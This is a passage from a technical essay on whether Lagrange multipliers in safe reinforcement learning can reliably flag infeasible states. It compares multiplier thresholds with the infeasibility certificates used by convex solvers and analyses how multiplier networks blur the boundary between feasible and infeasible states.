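This ratio estimates the multiplier of a typical state with an active constraint, but the threshold must be at least as large as the largest multiplier of any feasible state. In the one-step example with effort a², the gradients with respect to a have sizes 2a and 1. Suppose the states are spread evenly between s = 0 and s = 2 and the policy is already optimal. The average of 2a is then 1.5, so T = 1.5 and the detector falsely flags every feasible state above s = 0.75. If the states are spread evenly only between 0 and 1, T = 1 and the detector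 falsely flags half of the feasible states. The threshold therefore depends on which states the agent visits, even though the feasibility of each state is unchanged.

In the actual algorithm, a state's multiplier is tied even less closely to the ratio of gradient sizes, for two reasons. First, the policy loss in *Feasible Actor-Critic* includes a bonus for random behaviour, whose gradient also enters the balance. Second, all states share the policy's weights, so the balance holds for the sum over states. Gradients from different states can partly cancel, so the ratio need not equal any state's multiplier.

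Even a well-chosen threshold does not carry over from one task to another. If a designer multiplies all rewards by r and all constraint values by c, every finite multiplier changes by a factor of r/c. With an effort of 10a² instead of a², feasible multipliers settle at 20s, and the threshold of 10 that worked perfectly before now wrongly flags half the feasible states as infeasible. The ratio of gradients also changes by a factor of r/c, so recalculating it would correct for the new units, but reusing the old value of 2 would not.

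In Safety Gym, a cost of 10 per dangerous step with a limit of 100 would describe the same task as the original cost of 1 and limit of 10, but the matching threshold would be 0.2. Ma and colleagues multiply rewards by 0.2 in a separate set of walking tasks with a speed limit, but leave Safety Gym rewards unscaled. If they had scaled the Safety Gym rewards too, the matching threshold would have been 0.4, provided the bonus for randomness shrank in proportion.

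In Yu and colleagues' quadrotor task, a simulated drone must keep its height between 0.5 and 1.5, and the constraint value is the farthest it strays outside that range. The multiplier is therefore measured in reward per unit of height, and it would not make sense to use the same threshold for it as for a multiplier measured in reward per dangerous step.

Units also affect how fast a multiplier reaches its threshold. Multiplying the constraint value by c makes an infeasible state's multiplier grow c times as fast and lowers the appropriate threshold by a factor of c. For plain dual ascent, this has the same effect as multiplying the step size by c². The optimiser Adam largely removes the effect by rescaling the gradients, but then the learning rate matters more. In the quadrotor task, the learning rate of the multiplier network falls from 6·10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷, which is 50 to 80 times lower than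 in *Feasible Actor-Critic*. Multipliers from two training runs with such different learning rates would differ in size even on the same task.

The margin bound gives a rough check on whether 2 was a reasonable number. In Point-Button, a Safety Gym task in which a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, the highest average return of any algorithm that Ma and colleagues tested was 25.7, over episodes of up to 1,000 steps. If rewards arrived evenly, that would be about 0.026 per step, or a discounted sum of about 2.6. A robot that can stop where no obstacle reaches it can stay there and collect no reward and no cost. Its margin is then the full limit of 10, so its multiplier should be at most about 2.6 / 10, or 0.26. The bound would reach 2 only if the margin of such a zero-reward policy shrank to 1.3.

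By this estimate, a state with a multiplier above 2 is infeasible or fairly close to it, which supports the threshold's order of magnitude. The estimate is crude because it ignores the shared weights and the bonus for randomness. It also ignores that rewards in this task are concentrated around the buttons, so a robot near one gives up more reward by stopping.

### Caps and fixed penalties

The cap λ_max changes the training problem, while a threshold only affects how the multipliers are interpreted. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues, in *Joint Synthesis*, list the value of λ_max among their settings.

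For a fixed policy, the multiplier between 0 and λ_max that makes λ(s)·g(s) largest is λ_max if the policy violates the constraint, and zero if it satisfies the constraint with room to spare. Either way, the largest value is

λ_max·max{g(s), 0}.

Minimising the Lagrangian against the best capped multipliers is therefore the same as minimising

E[ −V(s) + λ_max·max{g(s), 0} ].

No multiplier remains in this expression. It is an ordinary penalty method, with one fixed weight on violations in every state. (Dual ascent optimises in the opposite order, choosing the multipliers first and letting the policy respond, and the two orders agree under strong duality.)

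The constrained problem and the penalty problem have the same solution at a feasible state only if the penalty is large enough. In the one-step example with the logarithmic effort and a cap of 10, the policy never brakes harder than 0.9, because beyond that point braking harder increases the effort term by more than it reduces the penalty. A car at s = 0.99 therefore violates its constraint by 0.09 however long training continues, and its multiplier stays at 10. A car at s = 1.01 also brakes at 0.9 and has a multiplier of 10. The detector can't distinguish between states above s = 0.9, and the policy violates the constraint in all of them, including the feasible ones.

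Lemma 6 in *Joint Synthesis* rules this out by requiring λ_max to exceed the optimal multiplier of every state that has a safe action. Ma and colleagues use the condition to prove a result about training the safety index, not about detection. In their proof, λ(s)·g(s) is zero at feasible states, and all infeasible states have the multiplier λ_max. The Lagrangian is therefore λ_max times the expected violation, plus a reward term that they treat as constant. Adjusting the safety index to lower the Lagrangian then reduces the violations that no action could avoid.

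If the cap were too low, the Lagrangian would still have this form, since the best capped multiplier is λ_max wherever the policy violates its constraint. But the expected violation would include feasible states where the penalty was too weak, so training would change the safety index to fix violations that a better policy alone could fix.

After long enough training, an infeasible state's multiplier is λ_max and a feasible state's multiplier is the smaller of λ*(s) and λ_max. A threshold T can therefore separate the two groups perfectly if and only if λ_max is larger than every λ*(s), which is also the lemma's condition. T can then be any value from the largest λ*(s) up to, but not including, λ_max. With effort a², a cap of 2.5 and a threshold of 2 are enough. With the logarithmic effort, no cap meets the condition, because the optimal multipliers of feasible states have no largest value.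 The lemma assumes that a largest value exists, which is true if there are finitely many states or if every feasible state has the same minimum margin and bounded rewards.

Choosing a cap involves the same problem as choosing a penalty, because a reliable cap also requires a bound on the largest λ*(s), which is unknown. Yu and colleagues remark that finding a good penalty coefficient relies on engineering intuition and can take a long time. They compare their method with a baseline that subtracts 0.5·h(s) from the reward at each step, where h(s) is the violation at that moment. This baseline differs slightly from the penalty method above. It penalises the violation at every step instead of the worst one and, as they write the formula, also increases the reward for staying well inside the limits.

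Setting the cap too high does less harm during training than setting a fixed penalty too high. At a feasible state, the multiplier settles near λ*(s), well below the cap, so the penalty is only about as strong as the constraint requires. A fixed penalty applies its full weight to every violation, however small. At an infeasible state, the multiplier rises to the cap and then acts like a fixed penalty of that size. Yu and colleagues want the policy to ignore reward at these states and make the worst violation as small as possible. They prove that capped training achieves this only in the limit as λ_max goes to infinity. In the logarithmic example with a cap of 10, a car at s = 1.5 brakes at 0.9 and violates its constraint by 0.6, although harder braking could bring the violation arbitrarily close to 0.5.

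Caps also help a detector recover from false alarms. Suppose that, with effort a², learning gets stuck at a = 0.1 for 10,000 updates. A feasible car at s = 0.6 violates its constraint by 0.5 throughout, and its multiplier rises to 500. When the policy starts to respond to the penalty, the car brakes fully and leaves a margin of 0.4, so the multiplier falls by 0.04 per update. It takes another 12,250 updates to fall to a threshold of 10. With a cap of 12, it takes only 50. Control engineers call this problem integrator windup, and limiting the accumulated value is a standard remedy. However, a detector with a cap can no longer rank infeasible states by severity, because their multipliers all end up at the cap.

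### Multipliers that cannot fall

Recovery of this kind requires g(s) to become negative, which cannot happen in the setting of Zhang and colleagues, where costs are never negative and the limit is zero. With their step size ρ, the multiplier after K exact updates is

λ_K(s) = λ₀(s) + ρ₀·g₀(s) + … + ρ_{K−1}·g_{K−1}(s),

where each term is the violation under the policy at that update, times the step size in use. The multiplier is a running total of past violations. A threshold on it tests whether the total has passed a certain amount, and it cannot distinguish a state that no policy can make safe from one that training took a long time to make safe.

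If the stuck car's constraint value is max{s − a, 0} instead of s − a, the multiplier still climbs to 500 while learning is stuck at a = 0.1. Once the policy responds, it minimises a² + 500·max{0.6 − a, 0} and brakes at exactly 0.6, which is the best safe behaviour. The violation is then zero, so the multiplier stays at 500. Capping the multiplier at 12 doesn't help, because it would stay there, above the threshold of 10. The detector therefore declares the state infeasible for the rest of training, even though the car is safe and its policy is optimal. With the signed constraint, the excess multiplier made the car brake too hard for a while, which brought the multiplier down.

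In this setting, a feasible state's multiplier no longer has a unique correct value. At s = 0.6, any λ of 1.2 or more makes a = 0.6 the best choice, so all these values are optimal, and the one training reaches depends on its history. Complementary slackness does not narrow the choice, since λ(s)·g(s) is zero for every λ(s) once the state is safe. The zero-finite-infinite table from *Feasible Actor-Critic* therefore does not apply. A state deep inside the feasible set keeps a positive multiplier if an early policy failed there.

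Zhang and colleagues describe their trained multipliers as well calibrated for identifying risk. A running total of violations can reasonably serve that purpose, since it is high for states where training often failed. But risk in this sense means how difficult a state was for the policies that training produced, and an infeasible state is only the extreme case.

Their rule for changing ρ complicates the total further. Training multiplies ρ by a constant factor whenever the root-mean-square violation over all states exceeds 1/ρ, up to a maximum ρ_max. This maximum limits the step size and the quadratic penalty, but not the multipliers. If some infeasible states keep appearing in the data, the overall violation cannot fall to zero, so once 1/ρ drops below it, every check raises ρ until it reaches ρ_max. Violations late in training then add more to the total than equally large ones early on,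 in both feasible and infeasible states.

A limit above zero allows multipliers to fall again, though often more slowly than they rise. In Safety Gym, the cost value lies between 0 and 100 and the limit is 10, so g(s) lies between −10 and 90. When the multipliers are stored in a table and updated by plain dual ascent, the largest possible decrease is a ninth of the largest possible increase, so one very bad estimate of g(s) can take nine or more good updates to undo.

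## How numerical solvers recognise infeasible problems

A numerical solver, like a multiplier detector, has to distinguish an infeasible problem from a feasible one that needs more iterations. *Infeasibility Detection in the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers for Convex Optimization* (Banjac, Goulart and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons why it is unreliable to stop once the iterates, including the multipliers, become very large. The limit has to be high to keep false alarms rare, the divergence is very slow in practice, and a large value only suggests infeasibility without proving it. The threshold T on λ(s) has all three weaknesses. Solvers instead check how fast the multipliers grow and in what proportions, because these can prove that the problem is infeasible.

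### Farkas' lemma

Take the one-step braking problem with s = 1.5, so that the car needs one and a half times the braking it has. Written as two constraints on the braking a, this is

1.5 − a ≤ 0 and a − 1 ≤ 0.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0.5 ≤ 0, which is false, so no a satisfies both. The proof consists of the weights 1 and 1, which anyone can check by doing the addition, without knowing how they were found. Such weights are called an infeasibility certificate. They must be non-negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it.

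The weights need not be equal. *Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming* (Applegate, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with the constraints x₀ + 2x₁ ≤ 2, 3x₀ + x₁ ≤ 2 and x₀ + x₁ ≥ 2. Adding 0.4 times the first to 0.2 times the second gives x₀ + x₁ ≤ 1.2, which contradicts the third.

Farkas' lemma guarantees that linear constraints always allow a proof of this kind. The system Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when some y ≥ 0 satisfies

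Aᵀy = 0 and bᵀy < 0.

The first condition makes the variables cancel, and the second makes what remains say that zero is at most a negative number.

### Certificates from diverging multipliers

Dual ascent produces the braking certificate without a separate search. Let λ be the multiplier of 1.5 − a ≤ 0 and ν that of a − 1 ≤ 0, both starting at zero, with effort a² and step size 0.1. The brake limit is now enforced only through ν, so intermediate steps may exceed it, and the braking that minimises the Lagrangian for given multipliers is a = (λ − ν)/2. Only λ rises for the first 22 updates. Then a passes 1, ν begins to rise too, and a settles at 1.25, where it violates both constraints by 0.25. From then on, each multiplier grows by 0.025 per update.

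The multipliers diverge, but their increments converge to equal values, and this 1-to-1 ratio is the certificate of infeasibility. The multipliers divided by the number of updates approach the same ratio more slowly. After 100 updates, λ is 4.2 and ν is 1.7, while the two increments already agree to within 0.1 per cent. If the car needs only s = 0.5, both increments go to zero.

Banjac and colleagues prove that multipliers can also reveal infeasibility in the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), which alternates between optimising the objective and projecting onto the constraint set, then adds the remaining difference between the two results to the multipliers. For convex problems with linear or quadratic objectives and a broad class of constraints, if the multiplier increments converge to a nonzero limit, that limit is a certificate of infeasibility. In one of their examples,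 x₁ and x₂ must each lie between 1 and 3 but sum to zero. The increments converge to (2/3, −2/3, −2/3), where the signs show which side of each two-sided constraint is used. Combining the constraints with these weights gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −4/3.

The proof uses the fact that, in a suitable measure of distance, an update never moves two runs of the algorithm further apart. Two runs from different starting points therefore stay within a fixed distance of each other, so their positions divided by the number of updates have the same limit. That limit is the smallest displacement that an update can produce, or come arbitrarily close to producing, from any point. If the problem has a solution, the update leaves some point unchanged, so the limit is zero.

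Applegate and colleagues interpret the limit for primal-dual hybrid gradient, a method suited to very large linear problems because it needs only matrix-vector products. When the constraints are infeasible but the dual problem is feasible, the multipliers diverge while the ordinary variables converge. Each multiplier's growth per update approaches the step size times the remaining violation of its constraint. The variables converge to a solution of a relaxed problem, in which each constraint has moved by that violation. In the braking example, moving both constraints by 0.25 makes a = 1.25 feasible.

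How soon the certificate appears depends on the problem. The error of the normalised iterate, which is the kth iterate divided by k, shrinks in proportion to 1/k. The increments have a weaker general guarantee, but under a nondegeneracy condition the set of active constraints eventually stops changing, and their error then falls geometrically. Applegate and colleagues saw this switch to geometric convergence in four infeasible test problems, though the number of iterations needed to reach it varied by orders of magnitude. In two others, the increments needed at least twice as many iterations as the normalised iterates to give a highly accurate certificate. They suggest that solvers check both.

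Banjac and colleagues warn against declaring infeasibility just because successive increments agree, since increments can repeat for many iterations before reaching their limit. A solver should instead substitute the increments into the certificate conditions. The general-purpose quadratic solver in *OSQP* (Stellato, Banjac and colleagues, 2017) does this. It requires the coefficients left over after cancellation to be at most 10⁻⁴ times the largest increment, and the constant to be negative by at least that amount. The size of the multipliers therefore doesn't affect either condition, although the units of the constraints still matter. *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025) gives an ADMM test that is exact to machine precision and needs no tolerance from the user. *Homogeneous Self-Dual Embedding via Perspective Functions* (2026) also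 computes candidate certificates from the iterates and tracks how far they are from satisfying the conditions.

Some infeasible convex problems have no certificate. Banjac and colleagues give an example equivalent to requiring x₁ ≥ 0, x₁ ≤ 0 and x₁·x₂ ≥ 1. The first two constraints force x₁ to be zero, which makes the third impossible, but a tiny positive x₁ and a huge x₂ come arbitrarily close to satisfying all three. The increments go to zero, as they would in a feasible problem. An arbitrarily small change to the constraints can make the problem feasible or give it a certificate of infeasibility. This is similar to the case of the car whose brakes can approach but never reach the necessary deceleration.

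### Large multipliers in feasible problems

The size of a multiplier can be misleading in interior-point methods. These methods add a barrier term, −μ·log(slack), for each constraint to keep the iterate away from the limits, and then shrink μ towards zero. At each stage, a constraint's multiplier is μ divided by its slack.

*On the behavior of Lagrange multipliers* (Haeser, Hinder and Ye, 2019) considers the constraints x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1. The only feasible point is x = 1, and any two equal non-negative multipliers are valid there, so the set of valid multipliers is unbounded. The constraints leave no interior for the barrier method, so suppose each is relaxed by a small amount r. At x = 1, both slacks are r and both multipliers are μ/r. If r shrinks faster than μ, the multipliers tend to infinity, although the problem is feasible throughout.

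With r fixed at 10⁻⁸, the largest multiplier in IPOPT, a popular interior-point solver, reached 10⁴ on the fourth iteration and fell to 9 on the next. Haeser and colleagues compared IPOPT on the same problem with a method that reduces the constraint violation and μ at the same rate, and that method's largest multiplier stayed below 1.5. A size threshold of 1,000 would therefore have raised a false alarm in IPOPT but not in the other method. The certificate check avoids this error because adding x − 1 ≤ 0 and 1 − x ≤ 0 gives 0 ≤ 0, which is not a contradiction.

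Problems with unbounded sets of valid multipliers are common. Haeser and colleagues found them in 64 of the 95 problems in NETLIB, a standard collection of linear problems. They arise when the constraints leave no slack, which is also when the margin bound on λ*(s) fails. Zhang and colleagues' zero-cost limit leaves no slack either, but dual ascent does not compute λ(s) by dividing μ by a slack. The interior-point result therefore shows that multipliers can become large, but does not predict how λ(s) will behave.

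Even failure to converge does not prove infeasibility. *A New Use of Douglas-Rachford Splitting and ADMM* (2017) includes a problem that has a solution but whose iterates do not converge.

When every point of a continuous region has its own multiplier, the multipliers can be unbounded even if the problem is feasible. Karl, Neitzel and Wachsmuth (2018), in *A Lagrange Multiplier Method for Semilinear Elliptic State Constrained Optimal Control Problems*, study the control of a physical quantity, such as a temperature, that must stay below a limit at every point. Their multiplier update adds a multiple of the violation at each point and cuts the result off at zero, just as dual ascent does for λ(s). They assume that the problem is feasible and that some control satisfies the limit with slack. The exact multiplier is still, in general, a measure, which can put a finite total weight on a single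 point, where no finite function value can represent it. A grid with cells 0.1 wide would store a total weight of 1 as a height of 10, and one with cells 0.01 wide would store it as a height of 100.

This can happen because one control affects the quantity at many points. Shared network weights similarly couple the constraints of different states, so λ(s) could have a tall, narrow peak at a feasible state.

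### When the problem is not convex

The convergence results above assume convexity, which neural-network policies lack. Solvers for non-convex problems usually settle for a weaker conclusion. Curtis, Gould and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptive Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, minimise

μ·(f(x) − c(x)ᵀy) + ½‖c(x)‖²,

where f is the objective, c(x) = 0 are the constraints, y are the multipliers and μ is a positive number that weights the Lagrangian against the violation. At each iteration the algorithm estimates how much a small step could reduce the violation. If the step it was about to take achieves too little of that reduction, it lowers μ, which gives the violation more weight. When the constraints are locally infeasible, the method is designed to end up minimising the violation alone.

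The method then stops at an infeasible stationary point, where the violation is positive and, to first order, no small step reduces it. A solution may still exist elsewhere. For example, the equation x³ − 3x + 4 = 0 has a solution near x = −2.2, but at x = 1 the left side, c(x), is 2, and small steps in either direction increase it. The method's multiplier estimate is y − c(x)/μ, so if c(x) stays at 2 while μ goes to zero and y stays bounded, the estimate diverges even though the problem is feasible. The same applies to the car whose policy is stuck at 2 m/s².

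Non-convexity can also hide infeasibility. Suppose a policy class contains only two policies and there are two starting states. One policy overshoots by 1 m in the first state and stops 2 m short in the second, and the other does the reverse, so neither is safe in both states. Using each policy once changes each multiplier by β − 2β, so dual ascent can alternate between the policies forever without either multiplier diverging. No certificate exists, because no non-negative weights make the weighted violation positive under both policies. The detector correctly classifies each state as feasible on its own, but training cannot produce a policy that is safe in both.

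### Growth per update as a test for λ(s)

As long as λ(s) stays above zero, its latest increment divided by β equals g(s), so a single increment reflects only how the current policy performs at s. A long record of increments is better evidence of whether s is feasible, provided the policy responds to the penalty well enough that the violation approaches δ(s) at an infeasible state and zero at a feasible one.

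The one-step example with the logarithmic effort, where size worked badly, shows the benefit.

| Updates | State | λ(s) | Latest increment divided by β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | s = 0.99, feasible | 38 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 | s = 1.01, infeasible | 52 | 0.029 |
| 100,000 | s = 0.99, feasible | 84 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | s = 1.01, infeasible | 215 | 0.015 |

After 100,000 updates, the multipliers differ by a factor of about 2.6 and the increments by a factor of nearly 8. Dividing the increments by β puts them in the units of the constraint, so a designer can choose a cut-off without knowing the largest multiplier of any feasible state. With a cut-off of 0.005, the false alarm at s = 0.99 ends after about 43,000 updates and the one at s = 0.999 after about 157,000. The earlier threshold of 100 on the multiplier's size separates s = 0.99 from s = 1.01 sooner, but its false alarm at s = 0.999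 never ends.

Several features of practical training would spoil the measurement. A multiplier at its cap has an increment of zero, so the designer would have to record the increment before applying the cap. Applegate and colleagues note that with changing step sizes their limiting growth vector is no longer well defined. Dividing the total growth by the sum of the step sizes works for plain dual ascent, but not for Adam. Noise also means that many estimates of g(s) must be averaged. If each has an independent error with standard deviation 1, bringing the standard error of the average down to a third of a violation of 0.01 takes 90,000 estimates. Averaging also doesn't remove consistent errors in the critic.

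Two training runs of a neural network can settle on different policies and give different multiplier growth rates at the same state, which the convex theory rules out. The growth rate then measures the constraint violation under the policy at which training stopped, much like the violation at an infeasible stationary point.

A certificate for s would have to show that g(s) is positive under every policy. Farkas' lemma makes the corresponding check easy for linear constraints because the variables cancel. For a neural network it would mean finding the global minimum of g(s) over the weights. With the safety value function there is a way round this, since one can check actions instead of policies. Suppose a bounded function W satisfies, for every state s and every action,

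W(s) ≤ (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), W(s′)},

where h is the violation at one moment and s′ the next state. Applying the inequality repeatedly along any trajectory shows that W(s) cannot exceed the worst violation on it. So if W(s) > 0, the state is infeasible, whatever shape the set of policies has. For the car at 10 m/s and 7 m, the discounted safety value of about 2.3 is such a proof.

If estimated values violate the inequality by at most e, W(s) can be too high by up to e/(1 − γ), so W(s) must exceed that amount. With γ = 0.99, the car's value of 2.3 m allows violations below 0.023 m. But the bound on e must hold for all states and actions. That requires a model of the dynamics or some other guarantee, which a sample of transitions cannot provide.

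Such a scheme would use the multipliers only to choose which states to check, and W for the proof. It is not yet established whether any reinforcement learning work has tested growth rates or checked certificates in this way.

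## How a neural network blurs the boundary

Most of the calculations so far have stored the multipliers in a table, but a multiplier network shares weights across states, so an update at one state also changes λ at others. Near the edge of the feasible set, infeasible neighbours can therefore make a feasible state's multiplier diverge, and neighbours that satisfy the constraint can hold down the multiplier of an infeasible state.

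Ma and colleagues move the weights by η times the average of g(x)·∇λ(x) over the sampled states x, where η is the learning rate and ∇λ(x) is the gradient of the multiplier at x with respect to the weights. For a small step, the multiplier at a state y changes by the inner product of ∇λ(y) with that step:

change in λ(y) ≈ η·E[ K(y, x)·g(x) ], where K(y, x) = ∇λ(y)·∇λ(x).

The kernel K measures how strongly an update at x affects the multiplier at y. K(y, y), the squared length of the gradient at y, acts as a step size for that state, so multipliers at two distant states with equal violations can still grow at different rates. Zhang and colleagues cite this distortion in arguing that gradient ascent on the weights is not true dual ascent on the multipliers. The distortion also weakens the growth-rate test, because dividing a multiplier's increment by the step size now gives a weighted mixture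 of violations at many states instead of g(s).

If K is zero for every pair of different states, the network behaves like a table. If K has the same value for all pairs, every multiplier changes by the same amount, in proportion to the average violation, so the method reduces to a single multiplier on that average. Real networks lie between these two cases. With a linear output layer, the derivative of λ with respect to the final bias is 1 at every state, which adds 1 to K for every pair, however far apart.

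### Two neighbouring states

The one-step braking problem, with constraint value g = s − a and effort a², shows both kinds of error. Take two equally likely states, A and B, and let the policy choose its braking in each separately. Scale the kernel so that K is 1 between a state and itself and c between A and B. The multipliers then change in proportion to

g(A) + c·g(B) at A, and g(B) + c·g(A) at B.

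Suppose A needs braking of 2, so it violates the constraint by at least 1, and B needs only 0.6. If a table stores the multipliers, λ(B) settles at 1.2. With a network and c = 0.5, A adds at least 0.5 to the change in λ(B), while full braking at B subtracts only 0.4. λ(B) therefore diverges under any policy, although B is feasible with a margin of 0.4.

In general, this false alarm is unavoidable if c·δ(A) exceeds B's margin. If A needs braking of only 1.2, its violation falls to 0.2 and λ(B) stays finite, settling at 1.4. At B, the car then brakes at 0.7 instead of 0.6, and this extra caution offsets A's influence. In Ma and colleagues' Safety Gym tasks, if a state had the largest possible violation, 90, under every policy, a false alarm would be unavoidable at an equally common feasible neighbour with the full margin of 10 whenever c exceeded 1/9.

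Misses occur when the feasible neighbour keeps its slack whatever the value of its multiplier. Suppose B needs no braking and has 0.4 to spare, while A needs 1.01 and is just infeasible. Suppose also that the network has a linear output and the policy step treats negative multipliers as zero. B then subtracts 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from the change in λ(A) at every update, so λ(A) stops rising when g(A) falls to 0.2, at λ(A) = 1.62. The car brakes at 0.81 and violates its constraint by 0.2 instead of the unavoidable 0.01. A threshold of 2, which separates the two groups perfectly in the table, never detects A.

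False alarms are harder to prevent than misses. No policy can bring g(A) below δ(A), so a large enough violation at A always outweighs the margin at its neighbour B. A miss happens only if the satisfied neighbours keep their slack and the network keeps letting that slack offset the violation.

### A boundary along a line

With many states, the width of the affected region depends on how far the kernel reaches. For example, cars might travel at 10 m/s at various distances from the obstacle, with brakes that stop them in 10 m. If the designer counts each metre of overshoot three times but each metre of slack only once, the feasible set stays the same, but δ now rises with slope 1 inside it and slope 3 outside. Training samples the distances uniformly, and K is a fixed Gaussian of width σ, so an update at one distance affects nearby distances more than far ones.

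At a feasible state t·σ inside the boundary, the kernel-weighted average of δ is

σ·[ 2φ(t) − t − 2t·Φ(−t) ],

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The expression is 0.80σ at the boundary, falls as t grows and reaches zero at t ≈ 0.44. Since g is never below δ and the kernel is never negative, the corresponding average of g is at least as large. Every feasible state within about 0.44σ of the boundary therefore has a diverging multiplier, however good the policy is. If σ is 2 m, the multipliers of cars between 10 and 10.87 m from the obstacle diverge, although all of them can stop in time.

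This is a lower bound on the width of the band because it assumes that the policy brakes as hard as possible in every feasible state. A policy that is also trained to maximize reward uses up much of the slack in those states, so they offset less of the violation in nearby states. As the multipliers grow, they push the policy towards harder braking, which reduces reward in states that did not need it. Beyond 0.44σ, the calculation doesn't show whether the multipliers diverge.

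The calculation also assumes small steps, accurate values of g, a linear output and sampling that extends several widths to either side of the boundary. The kernel of a real network is not Gaussian, changes during training and can be negative for some pairs of states. Where it is negative, a violation at one state lowers the multiplier at the other, and the argument from g ≥ δ no longer holds. K could be computed for a trained multiplier network using only gradients at pairs of states, but none of the papers discussed here on these networks reports it.

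Unequal sampling has the same effect as unequal slopes, because the average weights each state by how often it is drawn. With slope 1 on both sides and infeasible states drawn three times as often as feasible ones, the band is again 0.44σ wide. If infeasible states are drawn ten times as often, the band widens to 0.90σ.

If training instead draws feasible states three times as often as infeasible ones, the band moves to the infeasible side of the boundary. For infeasible states within 0.44σ of the boundary, the average of δ is negative, so their multipliers fall whenever the policy is as safe as possible throughout the neighbourhood. These multipliers can then remain finite, as λ(A) did in the two-state example. Training tends to shift the sampling toward feasible states, because an agent that learns to avoid danger visits fewer infeasible ones.

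### Output layers and starting values

How a network keeps its multipliers non-negative affects both errors. The settings for *Feasible Actor-Critic* list a linear output layer. Yu and colleagues pass the output z of their multiplier network through a softplus function, λ = ln(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive. Its slope is 1 − e^(−λ), so the kernel for λ at two states is the kernel for z multiplied by the slope at each state.

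The slope is almost 1 when λ is large but only 0.095 when λ is 0.1, so a satisfied state loses its influence on its neighbours as its multiplier shrinks. In the two-state example, B eventually stops holding λ(A) down, and λ(A) diverges after all. But a multiplier that has fallen to 0.1 also responds slowly to a new violation in its own state. With plain gradient ascent, its response is proportional to the square of the slope, so it rises about one hundredth as fast as a large multiplier.

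The final bias sets the size of the multipliers at the start of training. In *State-wise Safety in Autonomous Driving via Lagrangian-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis from the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology, Seo (2025) tested biases of 0, 20, 40 and 60. The method adds a softplus multiplier network to PPO. The tests used Point Goal, a Safety Gym task in which a robot drives to a goal among hazards. Each run lasted 1,000 epochs of 30,000 steps, with a learning rate of 0.0003 for the multiplier network.

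With a bias of 0, the return rose quickly for about 300 epochs, much as in unconstrained training, and then fell gradually as the multipliers grew. A bias of 20 gave the best combination of high return and low cost. At 40 and 60, the penalties were so strong from the start that training settled early on poor policies. The runs with biases of 0 and 20 ended with similar multipliers, but the run that started at 0 reduced the cost less. Seo suggests that the early violations had shaped the policy in ways that later penalties could not undo.

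The starting value can also determine how states that training never visits are classified. If the rest of the network contributes little at first, a bias of 0 gives a multiplier of about 0.7 and a bias of 20 gives one of about 20. A threshold of 10 then classifies an unvisited state as feasible in the first case and infeasible in the second, without any evidence about that state, until updates at other states change its multiplier.

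In a separate test with a bias of 0, Seo compared learning rates of 0.0003, 0.003 and 0.03 for the multiplier network. Only the lowest rate avoided returns near zero. At 0.003, the multiplier rose from about 200 at epoch 400 to about 500 at epoch 1,000, while the return declined. At 0.03, the multiplier grew rapidly and fluctuated widely. Seo recommends a bias between 0 and 20 and a learning rate close to that of the policy.

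The best bias did not carry over to another task. In Car Button, which has more obstacles, a bias of 20 made training unstable, so Seo started from 0. The thesis doesn't state how many random seeds were used for each setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The multiplier update in the thesis uses the immediate cost at each state, not the expected future cost. A car that can no longer stop but has not yet reached a hazard has no immediate cost, so its own update does not raise its multiplier. Seo nevertheless found that the trained network's output rose gradually as the robot approached an obstacle. Generalisation probably explains this, since only states inside a hazard or touching an obstacle receive upward updates and the network spreads the increase to nearby states. The blur gives a useful early warning here, but it depends on how close the robot is to the hazard, not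 on whether the robot can still stop.

### Rare visits and forgetting

The multiplier of a rarely visited state depends mostly on updates at neighbouring states. The two-state example of a miss, with a linear output and c = 0.5, shows this when training draws the infeasible state A once in a hundred samples and B the other 99 times. B then contributes 0.99 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.198 to the downward change at A, while A contributes only 0.01·g(A) to the upward change, so λ(A) can rise only if the violation exceeds 19.8. Even without braking, the violation is only 1.01, so λ(A) falls to zero. If the multipliers were stored in a table, λ(A) would slowly diverge.

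The opposite can happen to a feasible state that training seldom visits. If the neighbours it visits often are infeasible, their violations raise the feasible state's multiplier, and that state's own rare updates do little to lower it.

Forgetting happens when a state was once common in the data but no longer is. Suppose early training has raised λ(A) to 12, and the agent then learns to avoid A. If B is the only state left in the data, each update with step size 0.1 lowers λ(A) by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02. The multiplier falls below a threshold of 10 after 100 updates and reaches zero after 600, although A is still infeasible. By then, the penalty that kept the agent away is gone. If the agent returns to A, the violations raise λ(A) again, and the cycle can repeat.

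Zhang and colleagues cite both effects as reasons why multiplier networks oscillate more than single multipliers. Generalisation makes the network over-penalise safe regions near hazards, and shifts in the data make it forget valid penalties at states that are still dangerous. Their experiments measure return, cost and the resulting multipliers, but do not isolate the contribution of forgetting.

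A replay buffer delays forgetting by keeping old states in the training data. Zhang and colleagues train for 4 million environment steps with a buffer of 2 million. If the buffer discards the oldest entries first, as is usual, nothing from the first half of training remains at the end. If the agent visited an infeasible state only early on, later updates on other states can then change its multiplier.

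### When the policy network is the limit

The policy also shares weights across states, which can make a multiplier diverge even without any error in the multiplier network. Suppose one car must brake at 0.6 or harder to avoid an obstacle, and another must brake at 0.3 or less to clear a level crossing. Each state is feasible on its own. A policy that applies the same braking a in both has constraint values of 0.6 − a and a − 0.3, which add up to 0.3 for every a, so at least one constraint is always violated.

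With a separate multiplier for each state, dual ascent brings the braking to 0.45, which violates each constraint by 0.15. Both multipliers then grow at the same rate without limit, so the detector labels both states infeasible. By Farkas' lemma, weights of 1 and 1 prove that no policy of this form satisfies both constraints, but this does not establish whether either state is infeasible by itself.

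A neural network can usually tell two such states apart. It may still fail if they have similar inputs but need very different actions, since its output would have to change sharply in response to a small change in input. If the sensors return the same reading in both states, no network that uses only the current reading can choose different actions. The multiplier network also receives identical inputs, so it must return the same λ for both. This could happen in the Safety Gym tasks of Yu and colleagues, where the robot gets high-dimensional lidar readings instead of the full state.

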